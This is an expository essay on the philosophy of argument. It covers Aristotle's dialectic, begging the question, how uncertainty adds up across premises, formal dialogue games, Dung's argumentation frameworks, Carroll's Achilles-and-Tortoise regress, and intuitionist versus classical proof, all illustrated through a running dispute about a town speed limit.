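Aristotle says that people may refuse a true and familiar premise because it is so close to the conclusion that they can see what will follow if they grant it. He therefore tells questioners to hide their plan by asking for premises out of order, leaving the one they want most until last, sometimes raising an objection against themselves, and adding material the argument doesn't need. He says that such concealment is useful only in contests, and that someone investigating alone has no use for it. Dow argues that the value of Aristotle's dialectic in training and conversation derives from its value to inquiry, which would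 make these tricks a minor part of the skill.

One of them has some merit because, as Aristotle observes, people are readier to say what they really think if they can't tell which answer the questioner needs. Ben's remark about parking may have been more candid than what he says now. But he made it without considering what it implied about speed limits, and he is entitled to consider that before Ana holds him to it. She could have openly got an answer about as candid by asking him, before either of them had seen the record, how many injuries would justify a limit of 30.

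Aristotle also gives rules for the answerer. Because the premises of a good argument should be more acceptable than its conclusion, the answerer should refuse any that are less acceptable and grant the rest, even though they lead to defeat. Ben may therefore reject the premise that the council should follow its policy, but only if he finds it less acceptable than Ana's conclusion that the town should cut the limit. If Ana supports a general claim with many examples, Aristotle thinks it shows bad temper to refuse the claim without offering a counterexample, so Ben should say what makes this road an exception.

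### Begging the question

Ana could make the search succeed too easily by begging the question, that is, by using a premise that Ben could accept only by already accepting her conclusion. Aristotle lists five ways of doing this:

| What the arguer assumes | Example |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself, perhaps in other words | "30 is the right limit for this road." |
| A general claim that covers the case in dispute | "Every residential road should have a limit of 30", to show that this one should |
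| Particular cases of the general claim in dispute | "This road and the next one should have a limit of 30", to show that all residential roads should |
| The conclusion, one part at a time | "Medicine studies health" and "medicine studies disease", to show that it studies both |
| A claim that is true exactly when the conclusion is | "The side of a square has no common measure with the diagonal", to show that the diagonal has none with the side |

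The second and third kinds need some care. Ordinary reasoning applies general rules to particular cases and supports those rules with examples, and neither is a mistake in itself. Ana can rely on the rule that every residential road should have a limit of 30 if Ben has his own reasons for accepting it, but not if he would decide about the rule only after deciding about roads like this one.

Whether an argument begs the question can therefore depend on who hears it. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) discusses an example. Suppose I believe that Smith is in neither the dining hall nor the library. An acquaintance argues that Smith is in one or the other, that he isn't in the library, and that he must therefore be in the dining hall. The argument is valid, but I would accept its first premise only if I already accepted the conclusion. If I had just seen Smith enter a wing of the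 building that contains only those two rooms, the same argument would give me a good reason to look in the dining hall.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that an argument of this kind can beg the question and still be reasonable. This is plausible only if someone who begs the question can still have a reason to offer. Suber (1994), in *Question-begging under a non-foundational model of argument*, takes the middle position that such arguments are formally valid but should not persuade anyone, although they often do.

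*Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question* (2006) describes a split among philosophers over what is wrong with begging the question. Those who explain the fault in terms of knowledge and belief say the arguer has no reason, independent of the conclusion, to believe the premise. Those who explain it by the rules of dialogue say the arguer has used a premise that the other person hasn't granted and can't fairly be asked to grant. The second account matters more for Ana's search. She should check whether any claim supports itself further up the tree, but this catches only obvious circles, so she also needs to ask what reason *Ben* could have for each premise apart from her conclusion.

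Challengers can abuse the charge too. *Begging the Question* (2020) quotes the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who suspected that false charges of begging the question were more common than the fault itself. He thought many people make the charge as soon as they see that a premise would establish the conclusion, but every premise of a good argument helps to do that. To justify the charge, Ben would have to show that he couldn't have accepted the premise about council policy without first deciding that the limit should be 30, but he accepted it while talking about parking.

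### How small doubts add up

Marking a premise "accepted" hides how sure the challenger is of it. Near the end of the *Phaedo*, Socrates's friend Simmias says he can find nothing to distrust in the arguments but still feels some distrust, because the subject is so large and human beings are weak. Socrates says he is right. Simmias may be adding up doubts that are each too small to mention, though this can look like stubbornness.

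The American philosopher Ernest Adams studied how uncertainty passes from premises to conclusions. Call the probability that a claim is false its uncertainty, u. If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false can't be greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. So for premises P₁ to Pₙ and conclusion C:

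u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ).

Ten premises that are each 95 per cent likely have an uncertainty of 5 per cent each. Their sum is 50 per cent, so they guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 50 per cent likely. It can really be that low if the conclusion is false whenever a premise is, and no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent:

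| Premises, each 95% likely | Lowest possible probability of the conclusion | Lowest if the premises are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% |

These are minimum figures, and the conclusion is more likely when the premises tend to be true or false together. If all ten were true in exactly the same circumstances, the conclusion would be at least 95 per cent likely. Still, the table shows why Ana should prefer short arguments. When she answers a doubt, she usually replaces one premise with two or more, which helps only if Ben is considerably surer of the new ones. If he thought a premise was 85 per cent likely and she supported it with three others at 95 per cent, the new argument by itself would guarantee only the same 85 per cent.

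She could ask Ben to write a percentage next to each premise instead of "accepted". If he puts 99 per cent next to nine premises and 70 next to the tenth, she knows the tenth needs better evidence. If he puts 95 next to all of them, his doubt doesn't come from any single premise, and he can reasonably remain undecided about the conclusion.

### Arguing from premises one does not hold

Ana thinks little of the council's policy because nothing changes under it until people get hurt, but her best argument depends on Ben's respect for the policy. The English philosopher John Locke called this kind of argument *ad hominem*, by which he meant pressing a person with the consequences of their own principles or concessions. People now mostly use the phrase for attacks on someone's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations* and Locke's *An Essay Concerning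 Human Understanding* (1690) as the two main sources of the fallacies in modern textbooks.

Locke thought such arguments were a poor way to reach the truth, because a person can show that an opponent is wrong without being right. Ana's argument shows that Ben can't consistently trust the policy, accept the record and oppose the cut, but he could restore consistency by trusting the policy less. Someone who never trusted the policy learns nothing from the argument about whether the cut is a good idea.

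This seems too harsh in some cases. If Ben has good reasons for respecting the policy, such as knowing how carefully the engineers chose the threshold, the argument gives him a good reason to support the cut. His reasons are just as good even though Ana doesn't share them.

Rawls defended a version of this practice, which he called *conjecture*. A citizen argues from what she takes to be other people's religious or moral beliefs and tries to show that those beliefs are compatible with a reasonable view of political justice. For example, an atheist might argue from the Koran or the Bible that a believer can support religious freedom. Rawls required that conjecture be sincere and not manipulative. The citizen must openly explain what she is doing and say that she doesn't assert the premises herself.

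By that standard, Ana can tell Ben, "I wouldn't have written this policy, but you think the council should follow it, and following it means cutting the limit." She asserts only the content of the policy, the number of injuries and what follows from them, all of which she believes. She would deceive him if she pretended to admire the policy, because he might take her admiration as further evidence that it is sound.

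Being honest about rejecting a premise doesn't remove every objection to arguing from it. Suppose another neighbour plans his life by horoscopes, and Ana points to this month's advice to slow down. Even if she says openly that she thinks astrology is nonsense, she is encouraging him to decide about road safety on a basis she believes is irrelevant to it, and next month's advice might be to hurry. She doesn't have this worry with Ben, because she agrees that the number of injuries matters, even though she thinks the council's threshold is too high.

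## Formal dialogues and the rules that make them stop

Ana and Ben have argued without fixed rules, so they have no way to settle how often Ben may ask "why?" or who wins if he never stops. Logicians have approached such questions by turning argument into a game with rules for what a player may say at each point, what the players are then committed to, and when the game ends.

### Hamblin's "why?" move

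Charles Hamblin, who introduced the commitment store, published a game of this kind in 1970. Two players take turns, and each can see both stores. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) lists the moves. A player can make a statement, withdraw one by saying "No commitment", ask a yes-or-no question, ask "Why A?", or demand that the other player resolve a contradiction. A player can answer "Why A?" by withdrawing A or by stating both a reason B and the link "if B, then A". The other player can then challenge either statement.

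Hamblin also considered a rule that a reason may use only statements both players are already committed to. This would end the regress at the first answer, but he thought the rule unnecessarily strong. Under it, Ana couldn't answer a "why?" with anything new to Ben.

Asking "why?" takes little effort, so people can also use the question to avoid answering. In Walton's example, Alfred says that Bob stole Kathy's rake, and that Mary saw him take it from Kathy's yard. Dana replies that Mary has lied in the past. Instead of defending Mary's honesty, Alfred asks Dana to prove that Bob didn't steal the rake. Bob has a bill of sale, which counts against Alfred's claim.

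### A game that starts from concessions

Walton and Krabbe's 1995 game, *permissive persuasion dialogue*, begins after each player has declared some assertions and concessions. Prakken (2006) sets out its rules in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*. Players must defend their assertions but not their concessions, and they can't challenge their own commitments. If a player's commitments imply something the other player has asserted, the player must concede it or withdraw one of those commitments.

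Here is a simplified game about one of Ana's premises. The letters stand for these statements:

- S: Drivers on our road would slow down.
- N: Drivers slowed down in the next street.
- L: If N, then S.
- D: The same drivers use both streets.
- M: If D, then L.

Ana asserts S, and Ben has already conceded N.

| Move | Ana's store | Ben's store |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S | N |
| 1. Ben asks "Why S?" | S | N |
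| 2. Ana answers with N and L | S, N, L | N |
| 3. Ben asks "Why L?" | S, N, L | N |
| 4. Ana answers with D and M | S, N, L, D, M | N |
| 5. Ben concedes D and M | S, N, L, D, M | N, D, M |
| 6. Ben concedes S | S, N, L, D, M | N, D, M, S |

After move 2, Ben couldn't ask "Why N?" because N was in his commitment store. After move 5, his commitments implied L, and L and N together implied S, so he had to concede S or take back a commitment.

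The concession ended the regress for N, but the regress for L ended only because Ben accepted D and M. Suppose he had instead asked "Why D?" and then challenged a new premise after every answer. Each answer would add two statements to Ana's store and none to his. After ten answers, she would be committed to 21 statements and he would still be committed to one. Under the rules so far, he never has to accept anything. Walton and Godden describe a similar deadlock, in which one person answers everything with "No commitment".

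Walton and Krabbe prevent an endless game by fixing the number of turns in advance. If nobody has given way by the end, nobody wins. A sample game that Prakken works through ends this way after two turns each. But the limit also lets Ben avoid losing by asking questions until the turns run out.

### Restricting what players may say

Prakken reports that logicians generally can't prove that a dialogue will end unless its premises must come from a fixed body of information or from what the players already believe. Even with this restriction, a dialogue may not end.

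In a game Jim Mackenzie published in 1979, a player can't answer a challenge with a statement the other player has already challenged. If Ben has asked "Why p?" and then "Why q?", Ana can't defend q with p. The rule keeps her from arguing in a circle, but Ben can go on asking as long as she has new reasons.

If the language is limited enough, Ana will run out of statements to offer as reasons. Hamblin's game allows only a finite number of basic statements. With three, for example, there are 2³, or 8, combinations of true and false, so at most 2⁸, or 256, statements can differ in when they are true. If Mackenzie's ban also covered statements equivalent to the challenged ones, Ana would have nothing left to say in this example after at most 256 challenges, and she would lose to someone who had never given a reason for doubt.

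Researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool designed games in which players build arguments only from their own beliefs and what the other player has said. Prakken takes these games to also forbid repeating a move. In one example, Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga accepts that it has one and asks why an airbag makes a car safe. Paul can support this claim only with the claim itself, and the ban on repetition then ends the game without agreement. Another difficulty is that the rules refer to players' private beliefs, so an observer can't always tell whether someone has broken them.

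Walton's modification of Hamblin's game restricts the questions instead. The players first agree on a list of common knowledge, such as the claim that Los Angeles is in California. They can't withdraw these claims later, and nobody has to defend them. In a stricter version, nobody may challenge them. This saves a lot of time, but if Ana and Ben had put a mistake on the list, neither could correct it during the game.

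### Taking basic claims from the challenger

The German philosophers Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz used dialogue games to explain what words such as "and" and "if" mean. Lorenzen first proposed the idea in 1958. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* gives rules for attacking and defending each kind of statement:

| Statement | How the other player attacks it | How the speaker defends it |
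|---|---|---|
| A and B | Asks for one half | States that half |
| A or B | Asks for either half | Chooses a half and states it |
| If A, then B | States A | States B |
| Not A | States A | No defence, but the speaker may be able to attack A |

A basic claim, such as "injuries fell", contains none of these words, and nobody can attack it. But the proponent may state a basic claim only if the challenger has already stated it. The challenger may attack each of the proponent's statements only once, and a player with no move left loses.

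Suppose Ana claims that if p and q, then q and p:

| Move | Player | What the player says | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana | If (p and q), then (q and p) | Opening claim |
| 1 | Ben | p and q | Attacks move 0 |
| 2 | Ana | q and p | Answers move 1 |
| 3 | Ben | Asks for the first half | Attacks move 2 |
| 4 | Ana | Asks for the second half | Attacks move 1 |
| 5 | Ben | q | Answers move 4 |
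| 6 | Ana | q | Answers move 3 |

Ben has no move left, so Ana wins. She needed q at move 4 but couldn't state it yet, so she made Ben state it first. If he had asked for p at move 3, she could have got p from him in the same way.

Now suppose she claims only that if p, then q. Ben attacks by stating p. Ana has to answer with q, but Ben hasn't stated q, and she can't attack p because it is basic. She loses. She would lose even if her claim were "if cars slow down, injuries become less serious" and it were true, because the game tests only what follows from the logical words.

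A claim is valid if Ana, who defends it, has a *winning strategy*, a plan that leads to a win whatever Ben does. Winning one game is not enough, because Ben may have played badly. For example, Ana can win with "p and (if p, then p)" if Ben asks for the second half, but she loses at once if he asks for the first. A winning strategy uses only basic claims that Ben has to state himself, so it works whatever those claims mean and whether or not they are true. It is also very close to a proof, since each choice open to Ben is a case the proof has to cover, and each of Ana's replies is a step in dealing with that case. In 1985 Walter Felscher showed how to turn any winning strategy into a proof and vice versa. Alama (2013), in *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games*, notes that an earlier argument by Lorenz had gaps.

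Felscher's result concerned *intuitionistic* logic, which doesn't accept every claim of the form "p or not p". If Ana makes such a claim, Ben asks her to assert one half. She can't state p before he does, so she says "not p", and he attacks by stating p. She could now answer his original question with p, but the intuitionistic rules don't let her answer it twice. The rules for classical logic, the kind in most textbooks, let her answer again, so she wins. In these games, whether "p or not p" is a law of logic therefore depends on whether the proponent may change an earlier answer.

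Alama thinks some of the rules look arbitrary and that nobody has given a compelling account of why rational people should follow them. Small changes to the rules can also have odd effects. If a player can always win with p and with "if p, then q", we would expect the player to be able to win with q. Alama asks which sets of rules guarantee this.

These games break statements into smaller and smaller parts, but *Dialogues for proof search* (2014) points out that they can still go on for ever, even without words such as "every" and "some". Suppose Ana claims that if p isn't false, then p is true. Ben attacks this by stating that p isn't false. Ana attacks his statement by stating "not p", and Ben attacks that by stating p. Under the intuitionistic rules, Ana can't go back and answer Ben's first attack, but she can repeat her own attack, and he can repeat his reply, without end. The rules in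 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) prevent this by having each player choose a number at the start, which limits how often that player may attack the same statement.

The rule about basic claims stops the regress of premises in a different way. Ben never needs to ask why a basic claim is true, because Ana can use only those he has stated himself. But this also means she can't establish any fact he hasn't granted. Alama notes that a game can't begin with a basic claim, so Ana couldn't open with "injuries fell in the neighbouring town". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some recent versions let the challenger question basic claims, and the proponent then has to say what they rest on. Ben could presumably question that answer too.

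### Arguments that attack each other

In *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, Prakken distinguishes dialogue games from systems that determine which conclusions follow from a given body of information, which may be incomplete or inconsistent. Phan Minh Dung's 1995 system, which is of the second kind, leaves out what arguments are about and records only which arguments attack which.

Dung's most cautious rule, called *grounded semantics*, works in rounds. The first round includes every argument that has no attackers. Each later round adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already included. The process ends when a round adds nothing.

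Suppose Ana and Ben have these three arguments:

- A: The cut will reduce injuries here, because injuries fell in the neighbouring town after the same cut.
- B: Speed bumps caused that fall, so it says nothing about the limit.
- C: Builders put in the bumps in December, after injuries had already fallen.

Suppose argument C attacks argument B, and B attacks argument A. In the first round, C stands because nothing attacks it. In the second round, A stands because C attacks its only attacker, B. B never stands because nothing attacks C, so the result is A and C.

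If Ben finds an argument D that attacks C, then D and B stand and A no longer does. In a chain like this, the last argument stands, the one before it doesn't, and the pattern alternates back to the start. Adding an argument that attacks the last one therefore reverses the result for every earlier argument, however long the chain is. In Atkinson and Peijnenburg's chain of probabilities, by contrast, a reason 50 steps back hardly mattered.

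Now suppose the chain never ends, with A₁ attacking A₀, A₂ attacking A₁, and so on. Every argument has an attacker, so none stands in the first round. The second round then has no standing arguments to defend the others, so the cautious rule accepts nothing.

Dung also defined bolder rules. One accepts any set of arguments that don't attack each other and together attack all their attackers, provided no more arguments can be added without breaking these conditions. The endless chain has two such sets, the even-numbered arguments (A₀, A₂, A₄, …) and the odd-numbered ones (A₁, A₃, A₅, …), and nothing in the chain favours either set.

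A bare "why?" isn't an argument, so it can't attack one in Dung's system. Ana's argument stands until Ben produces a counterargument, much as a claim does on Williams's default-and-challenge model. But an argument can stand merely because nobody has looked hard for an objection.

Prakken applied a similar rule to the moves in a dialogue, and there "why?" does count as an attack. Ben's question defeats Ana's claim until she gives a reason. Her reason restores the claim until he asks another question. If they stop, whoever made the last attack is ahead. Ben can avoid losing by continually challenging premises, which Prakken calls "filibustering". One remedy is to fix in advance some information that both players must respect. Another is to let a third party reverse the burden of proof, so that Ben has to argue against the premise he challenged.

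### Labelling the premises

Dung's system doesn't look inside arguments, so it can't distinguish a doubtful premise from a secure one. Later systems add this information. ASPIC+, which Prakken and colleagues developed, gives premises labels that determine what a challenger can do about them. A version from 2010 had four:

| Label | What a challenger can do | Possible example from Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
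| Fixed | Nothing | Cars seriously injured six people here in five years |
| Ordinary | Give a counterargument, which may fail if it is weaker than the premise | Drivers here would react as they did in the next street |
| Assumed | Give a counterargument, however weak | The police haven't changed how they count injuries |
| At issue | Reject the premise unless Ana gives an argument for it | Small delays never outweigh a serious injury |

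The label "at issue" restores the demand for reasons only for the premises that have it. *Assumption-based argumentation*, which Robert Kowalski, Francesca Toni and others developed in the 1990s, is simpler. It builds arguments from rules and assumptions, and only the assumptions can be attacked. Each assumption has a contrary, such as "the police have changed how they count". An argument for the contrary attacks every argument that relies on the assumption.

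Knoks's *Conciliatory reasoning, self-defeat, and abstract argumentation* uses a related division in a formal model of how people should respond to disagreement. The reasoner in the model has hard information, of which it is certain, and default rules, which allow exceptions. Given that Tweety is a bird, it concludes by default that Tweety flies. If it then learns that Tweety is a penguin, it drops that conclusion and sets aside the rule about birds.

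Labels let Ana and Ben treat different premises in different ways, but someone has to choose the labels. If the system labels the police record as fixed and Ben thinks it is unreliable, he has no move for challenging it. He would have to dispute the label before the game began, which risks the same regress as arguing in the opening stage.

### What each rule costs

A rule that guarantees an end has to restrict Ben's questions, restrict Ana's answers, or stop the game while both still have something to say. The costs are easiest to compare if Ben asks "why?" whenever the rules let him and never gives a reason for doubt:

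| Rule | What happens to Ben's questions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of turns | They continue until time runs out | Delay can prevent a result |
| No return to challenged statements | They continue while Ana has new reasons | She may lose without facing an objection |
| Premises only from existing beliefs, no repetition | They end when she has nothing new to say | The game may end at a claim she can only repeat |
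| Agreed common knowledge | He can't usefully question listed claims | Shared mistakes are safe from criticism |
| Basic claims only from the challenger | He has no basic claims to question | Ana can't tell him any new facts |
| Dung's cautious rule | They have no effect | Weak arguments stand if nobody attacks them |

The best rule depends on what the game is for. Lorenzen and Lorenz's rule suits logic, where the aim is to find out what follows from a claim, whatever the facts are. It would be useless at a public meeting about traffic, where people come partly to hear facts they don't know. A combination of rules seems better there. The chair could put the police record on an agreed list, let Ana introduce new evidence, and, after Ben has asked two or three questions, ask him to say what he thinks is wrong with it. If new evidence casts doubt on the record, the chair should take it off the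 list.

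## Disagreement about whether premises support a conclusion

In the game about drivers slowing down, the rules required Ben to concede S once he had accepted statements that implied it. Outside a game, he can accept every premise and still ask why he should accept the conclusion. Ana then has to defend the step from the premises to the conclusion, and a second regress can begin.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

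Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, described this regress in a short dialogue in the journal *Mind* in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles writes down two premises and a conclusion from the first proof in Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
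- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise points out that there are two ways to avoid accepting Z. One reader might agree that Z follows from A and B, but doubt A or B. Another might accept A and B, but doubt that Z must be true if they are. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second reader and force it by logic to accept Z.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the link as a further premise, C. It agrees as soon as he has written C down, but it still doesn't accept Z. After all, someone might accept A, B and C and fail to see that Z follows from all three. Achilles therefore needs another link, and then another:

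| Round | Premises the Tortoise has now accepted | Link it still wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A; B; C (if A and B are true, Z must be true) | D |
| 2 | A; B; C; D (if A, B and C are true, Z must be true) | E |
| 3 | A; B; C; D; E (if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true) | F |

Some months later Achilles is still writing. By the Tortoise's count they have reached step 1,001, with several million to come.

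More premises can't help, because the Tortoise already has enough of them and still won't draw the conclusion. From round 1 onwards, it accepts some claims and also accepts that if those claims are true, Z is true. Anyone who follows the rule *modus ponens* (from P, and if P then Q, infer Q) would infer Z. Achilles responds each time by adding another "if–then" premise, which is useful only to someone who follows that rule.

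In *The Necessary Existence of Inference-Claims*, Botting (2021) gives another reason why such a premise adds no support. If A and B already justify Z, then C isn't needed. If they don't, then C is false, and by adding it Achilles only replaces a bad inference with a false premise.

Adding a link sometimes helps. If Ana told Ben that the two towns' roads were alike, he could check by looking at them. But the Tortoise learns nothing about triangles from C that it didn't know from A and B. Plumer (2018), in *Informal Logic's Infinite Regress*, similarly notes that a child who keeps asking "why?" gets a new reason each time, whereas Achilles keeps giving the same answer.

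Nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), introducing a volume of essays on it, report that philosophers have not agreed on a solution after more than 120 years.

### Following a rule

The most common diagnosis is that Achilles mistakes a rule for a premise. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1903 that "therefore" is a different notion from "implies", and many later philosophers have agreed. On this view, *modus ponens* is a rule people follow when they infer a conclusion from premises. Writing it down as another premise is like adding "mix everything together" to a list of ingredients, which leaves the ingredients unmixed.

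This seems right, but it doesn't explain what following a rule involves. Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, sets out a dilemma that Paul Boghossian raised in 2014. If following a rule is just a tendency to think in a certain pattern, then the account includes patterns of thought that aren't reasoning. Pavese (2021), in *Reasoning and Presuppositions*, borrows the example of a depressed person whose happy thoughts always set off unhappy ones. It would make little sense to ask whether the happy thought justifies the unhappy one.

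Suppose instead that a person who follows a rule is guided by it. They would then seem to reason that the rule lets them infer Q from premises of a certain form, that these premises have that form, and that they may therefore infer Q. But this reasoning is another inference, which needs a rule of its own, so the regress starts again. Boghossian suggests accepting rule-following as something basic that we can't explain further.

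*Logical expressivists* hold that knowing *modus ponens* is having a favourable attitude towards drawing certain conclusions from certain premises, rather than knowing a truth. They argue that only their view escapes Carroll's regress. In *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress*, Besson (2019) rejects this argument and defends the view that people know logical principles as truths.

Botting asks why the Tortoise couldn't doubt a rule as easily as a premise. Achilles doesn't write rules in his notebook, but the Tortoise can still doubt an unwritten rule. This seems a fair objection if the aim is to persuade the Tortoise. Distinguishing rules from premises may explain how people who follow *modus ponens* can reach a conclusion in a few steps, but it gives Achilles no way to persuade someone who doesn't follow that rule.

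### What "therefore" takes for granted

Pavese's own diagnosis starts from how people use the word "therefore". Suppose someone says, "Mary is English. Therefore, she is brave." The speaker is committed to bravery following from being English, but hasn't stated it. If a listener answers "That's false", they seem to be denying that Mary is English or that she is brave. To reject the inference, they have to say something like "Wait a minute, that doesn't follow."

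The idea also remains when the sentence becomes a question. Someone who asks "Is Mary English and, therefore, brave?" is asking about Mary, but takes for granted the link between being English and being brave. Linguists call this kind of assumption a *presupposition*. Similarly, someone who says "My sister is arriving today" presupposes that they have a sister.

On Pavese's account, every argument presupposes that its conclusion follows from its premises. When the Tortoise makes Achilles state this presupposition, it becomes another premise. Achilles then has a new argument, which presupposes that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set of premises. However many of these presuppositions he states, the argument he is using always has another.

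The German logician Gottlob Frege thought we could at least require anyone giving a proof to state every proposition they use without proving it. Pavese concludes that this is impossible, because all reasoning takes something for granted. Pavese compares reasoning to a machine that dispenses balls. The ball and the slope of the machine both affect how fast the ball comes out, but the slope isn't another ball.

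This account also explains why the Tortoise seems unreasonable. Speakers can normally expect other people to take obvious things for granted, and simple cases of *modus ponens* are about as obvious as anything can be. But Pavese accepts that it can be reasonable to challenge a step that isn't obvious. That exception is more relevant to Ana and Ben than the Tortoise's challenge is, because people rarely doubt *modus ponens* but often disagree about how much a comparison between two towns proves.

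### Saying that an argument is good

Plumer denies that an argument includes the assumption that its premises support its conclusion. Many textbooks say the premises of a good argument are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient for it. In Plumer's view, a regress starts when people treat these standards as part of the argument.

Ana might argue that the two towns' roads are equally wide and busy, that injuries fell in one town after the speed limit was cut, and that they would therefore fall in the other. Some theorists would add a premise that width and traffic are relevant to injuries. But if the argument is incomplete without that premise, it surely also needs a premise that the new one is relevant, and so on without end. A similar regress starts if every premise needs another premise that it is acceptable.

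Plumer proposes leaving such claims out. We use relevance to judge an argument, and Ana can't make her premises relevant by saying that they are. Plumer compares this to naming a chain of shops "Best Buy", which doesn't make it the best place to buy anything. Ben can still ask why width matters, and Ana could give him a new reason by telling him that people drive faster on wide roads.

The standard of sufficiency leads back to Carroll. Suppose someone argues that grass is green because snow is white. Adding "if snow is white, grass is green" makes the argument valid. Plumer points out that if every argument contained such a link, every argument would be valid. So, on this view, a person who argues *infers* the conclusion without *claiming* that it follows, though they are still committed to the link in that they couldn't consistently deny it. *Inference Claims as Assertions* (2021) defends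 the opposite view, that a person who states an argument also asserts that the conclusion follows.

Botting replies to Plumer that people who argue are trying to give a good argument, so they rely on the conclusion following from the premises. A full account of their reasoning should include everything they rely on, including this link. Botting thinks this needn't start a regress. If Ana argues "P, so Q", we complete the account of her reasoning by adding "if P, then Q". The longer argument has its own link, but Ana never gave that argument, so we have no reason to add its link. Adding it would be harmless, since it follows from what is already there.

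Botting says of the Tortoise that someone stubborn enough can doubt *modus ponens* all their life, and that any attempt to prove it will rely on it. Botting regards this as a plain fact about argument rather than a puzzle.

Botting seems right that stating one link is harmless, and Plumer seems right that stating it doesn't improve the argument. The disagreement makes little difference to Ben, because if Ana is committed to the link, he can ask her to defend it whether or not she has claimed it.

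### When two people have different standards

The Tortoise is a joke, but sincere people do disagree about which arguments are good. Melchior (2024), in *Meta-regresses and the limits of persuasive argumentation*, works out what follows when they do. He calls an argument *rational* if the truth of its premises supports its conclusion in an appropriate way, whether or not the premises are in fact true. He then defines two kinds of people:

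- A *subjectively rational speaker* presents an argument only if they believe that it is rational.
- A *subjectively rational hearer* believes a conclusion because of an argument if and only if they believe its premises and believe that the argument is rational.

These people follow their own standards, which may be mistaken. The hearer doesn't resist an unwelcome conclusion that their standards support, or accept a pleasant one that their standards don't support.

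Suppose the speaker argues that Peter has been late for the past few days, so he will be late today. The hearer agrees that he has been late, but thinks that the past tells us nothing about the future. By definition, this argument can't persuade them. The speaker can respond with an argument about the argument:

1. The argument about Peter predicts the future from a pattern in the past.
2. Arguments of that kind are usually rational.
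3. So the argument about Peter is probably rational.

The hearer rejects the second premise. The speaker might reply that such predictions have usually come true, but that is also an argument from the past to the future. If the hearer instead doubts whether the new argument is rational, the speaker needs a third argument to defend it, then a fourth to defend the third. Melchior calls this a *meta-regress*.

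He concludes that the speaker can persuade the hearer by argument only if the hearer already regards at least one of these arguments as rational, whether it is about Peter or about another argument. Even a speaker who could give infinitely many arguments would fail if the hearer thought all of them were bad. Oddly, the two people fail because they both stick to their standards. A hearer who sometimes believed the conclusions of arguments they thought were bad might be easier to persuade.

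Melchior assumes that the speaker is honest and that the hearer has no separate evidence against the conclusion. He also treats belief as all or nothing, though he expects similar results for degrees of belief. Those results might be less clear-cut, because a hearer who is unsure whether past patterns predict the future could still become a little more confident that Peter will be late.

The result also leaves several ways to persuade someone. The hearer might trust the speaker's word that the argument is good, or the speaker might show the hearer Peter arriving late, much as Bronner's speaker shows the broken watch. A speaker could also use an argument that only the hearer thinks is good, but would then no longer count as subjectively rational. Even a speaker who was open about this would face the same worry as Ana did about the horoscope.

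It is better if the hearer already accepts a suitable standard for independent reasons. Suppose the council lowered the speed limit in the next street but not in four similar streets, and measured that drivers slowed down only in the next street. Ben accepts the measurements but doubts that comparing streets can show what a lower limit does. But he is a pharmacist and has long trusted trials that compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't. Ana can argue that the council made the same kind of comparison. Ben might object that researchers choose at random who gets the drug, while the council didn't choose the street at random. They would then be arguing about whether a standard they share fits this case, and Ana wouldn't have to defend the standard itself.

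### Using only the rules both sides accept

Two people can also set aside a disputed rule and look for another argument for the same conclusion. Mathematics provides clear examples, because some mathematicians disagree about logic itself. Pavese notes that classical logic assumes that a claim follows from the denial of its denial, while intuitionistic logic doesn't. The two logics also differ over the *law of excluded middle*, "p or not p". Intuitionists assert a statement of this form only if they have a way to establish one of its halves.

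Suppose Max uses classical logic and Iris is an intuitionist. He wants to convince her that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b (a to the power b) is rational. A rational number is one that equals a fraction of two whole numbers. Max first argues:

1. √2^√2 is either rational or irrational.
2. If it is rational, let a and b both be √2.
3. If it is irrational, let a be √2^√2 and let b be √2. Then a^b = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2^2 = 2, which is rational.
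4. So there is such a pair in either case.

Iris accepts the arithmetic but not the first step, because Max hasn't shown which half of it is true. She also thinks that a proof that a pair exists should let her find the pair, and this one leaves her with two candidates. Max could defend the law of excluded middle, but an argument that relied on it wouldn't persuade her.

He offers her a different proof. Let a be √2, and let b be log₂9, the number for which 2^b = 9. Then:

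a^b = (2^½)^b = (2^b)^½ = 9^½ = 3.

Iris already accepts the usual proof that √2 is irrational, so Max only has to show that log₂9 is irrational too. Suppose log₂9 equals m/n, where m and n are positive whole numbers. Then 2^(m/n) = 9, so 2^m = 9^n. But 2^m is even and 9^n is odd, so they can't be equal, and log₂9 must be irrational.

Iris accepts this proof because intuitionists allow people to show that a claim is false by deriving a contradiction from it. They don't, in general, allow people to prove a claim true by deriving a contradiction from its negation. Max also accepts the proof, because classical logic includes all the rules it uses. They now agree about the numbers but still disagree about excluded middle.

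The shared rules also limit what Iris can say against the law. Suppose "p or not p" were false for some claim p. Then p couldn't be true, since that would make "p or not p" true. But if p isn't true, "not p" is, which again makes "p or not p" true. That contradicts the supposition, so "p or not p" can't be false. Iris accepts every step up to here, but she stops because moving from "it can't be false" to "it is true" requires the rule about denying a denial. So although she can decline to assert the law, she can't give a counterexample to it.

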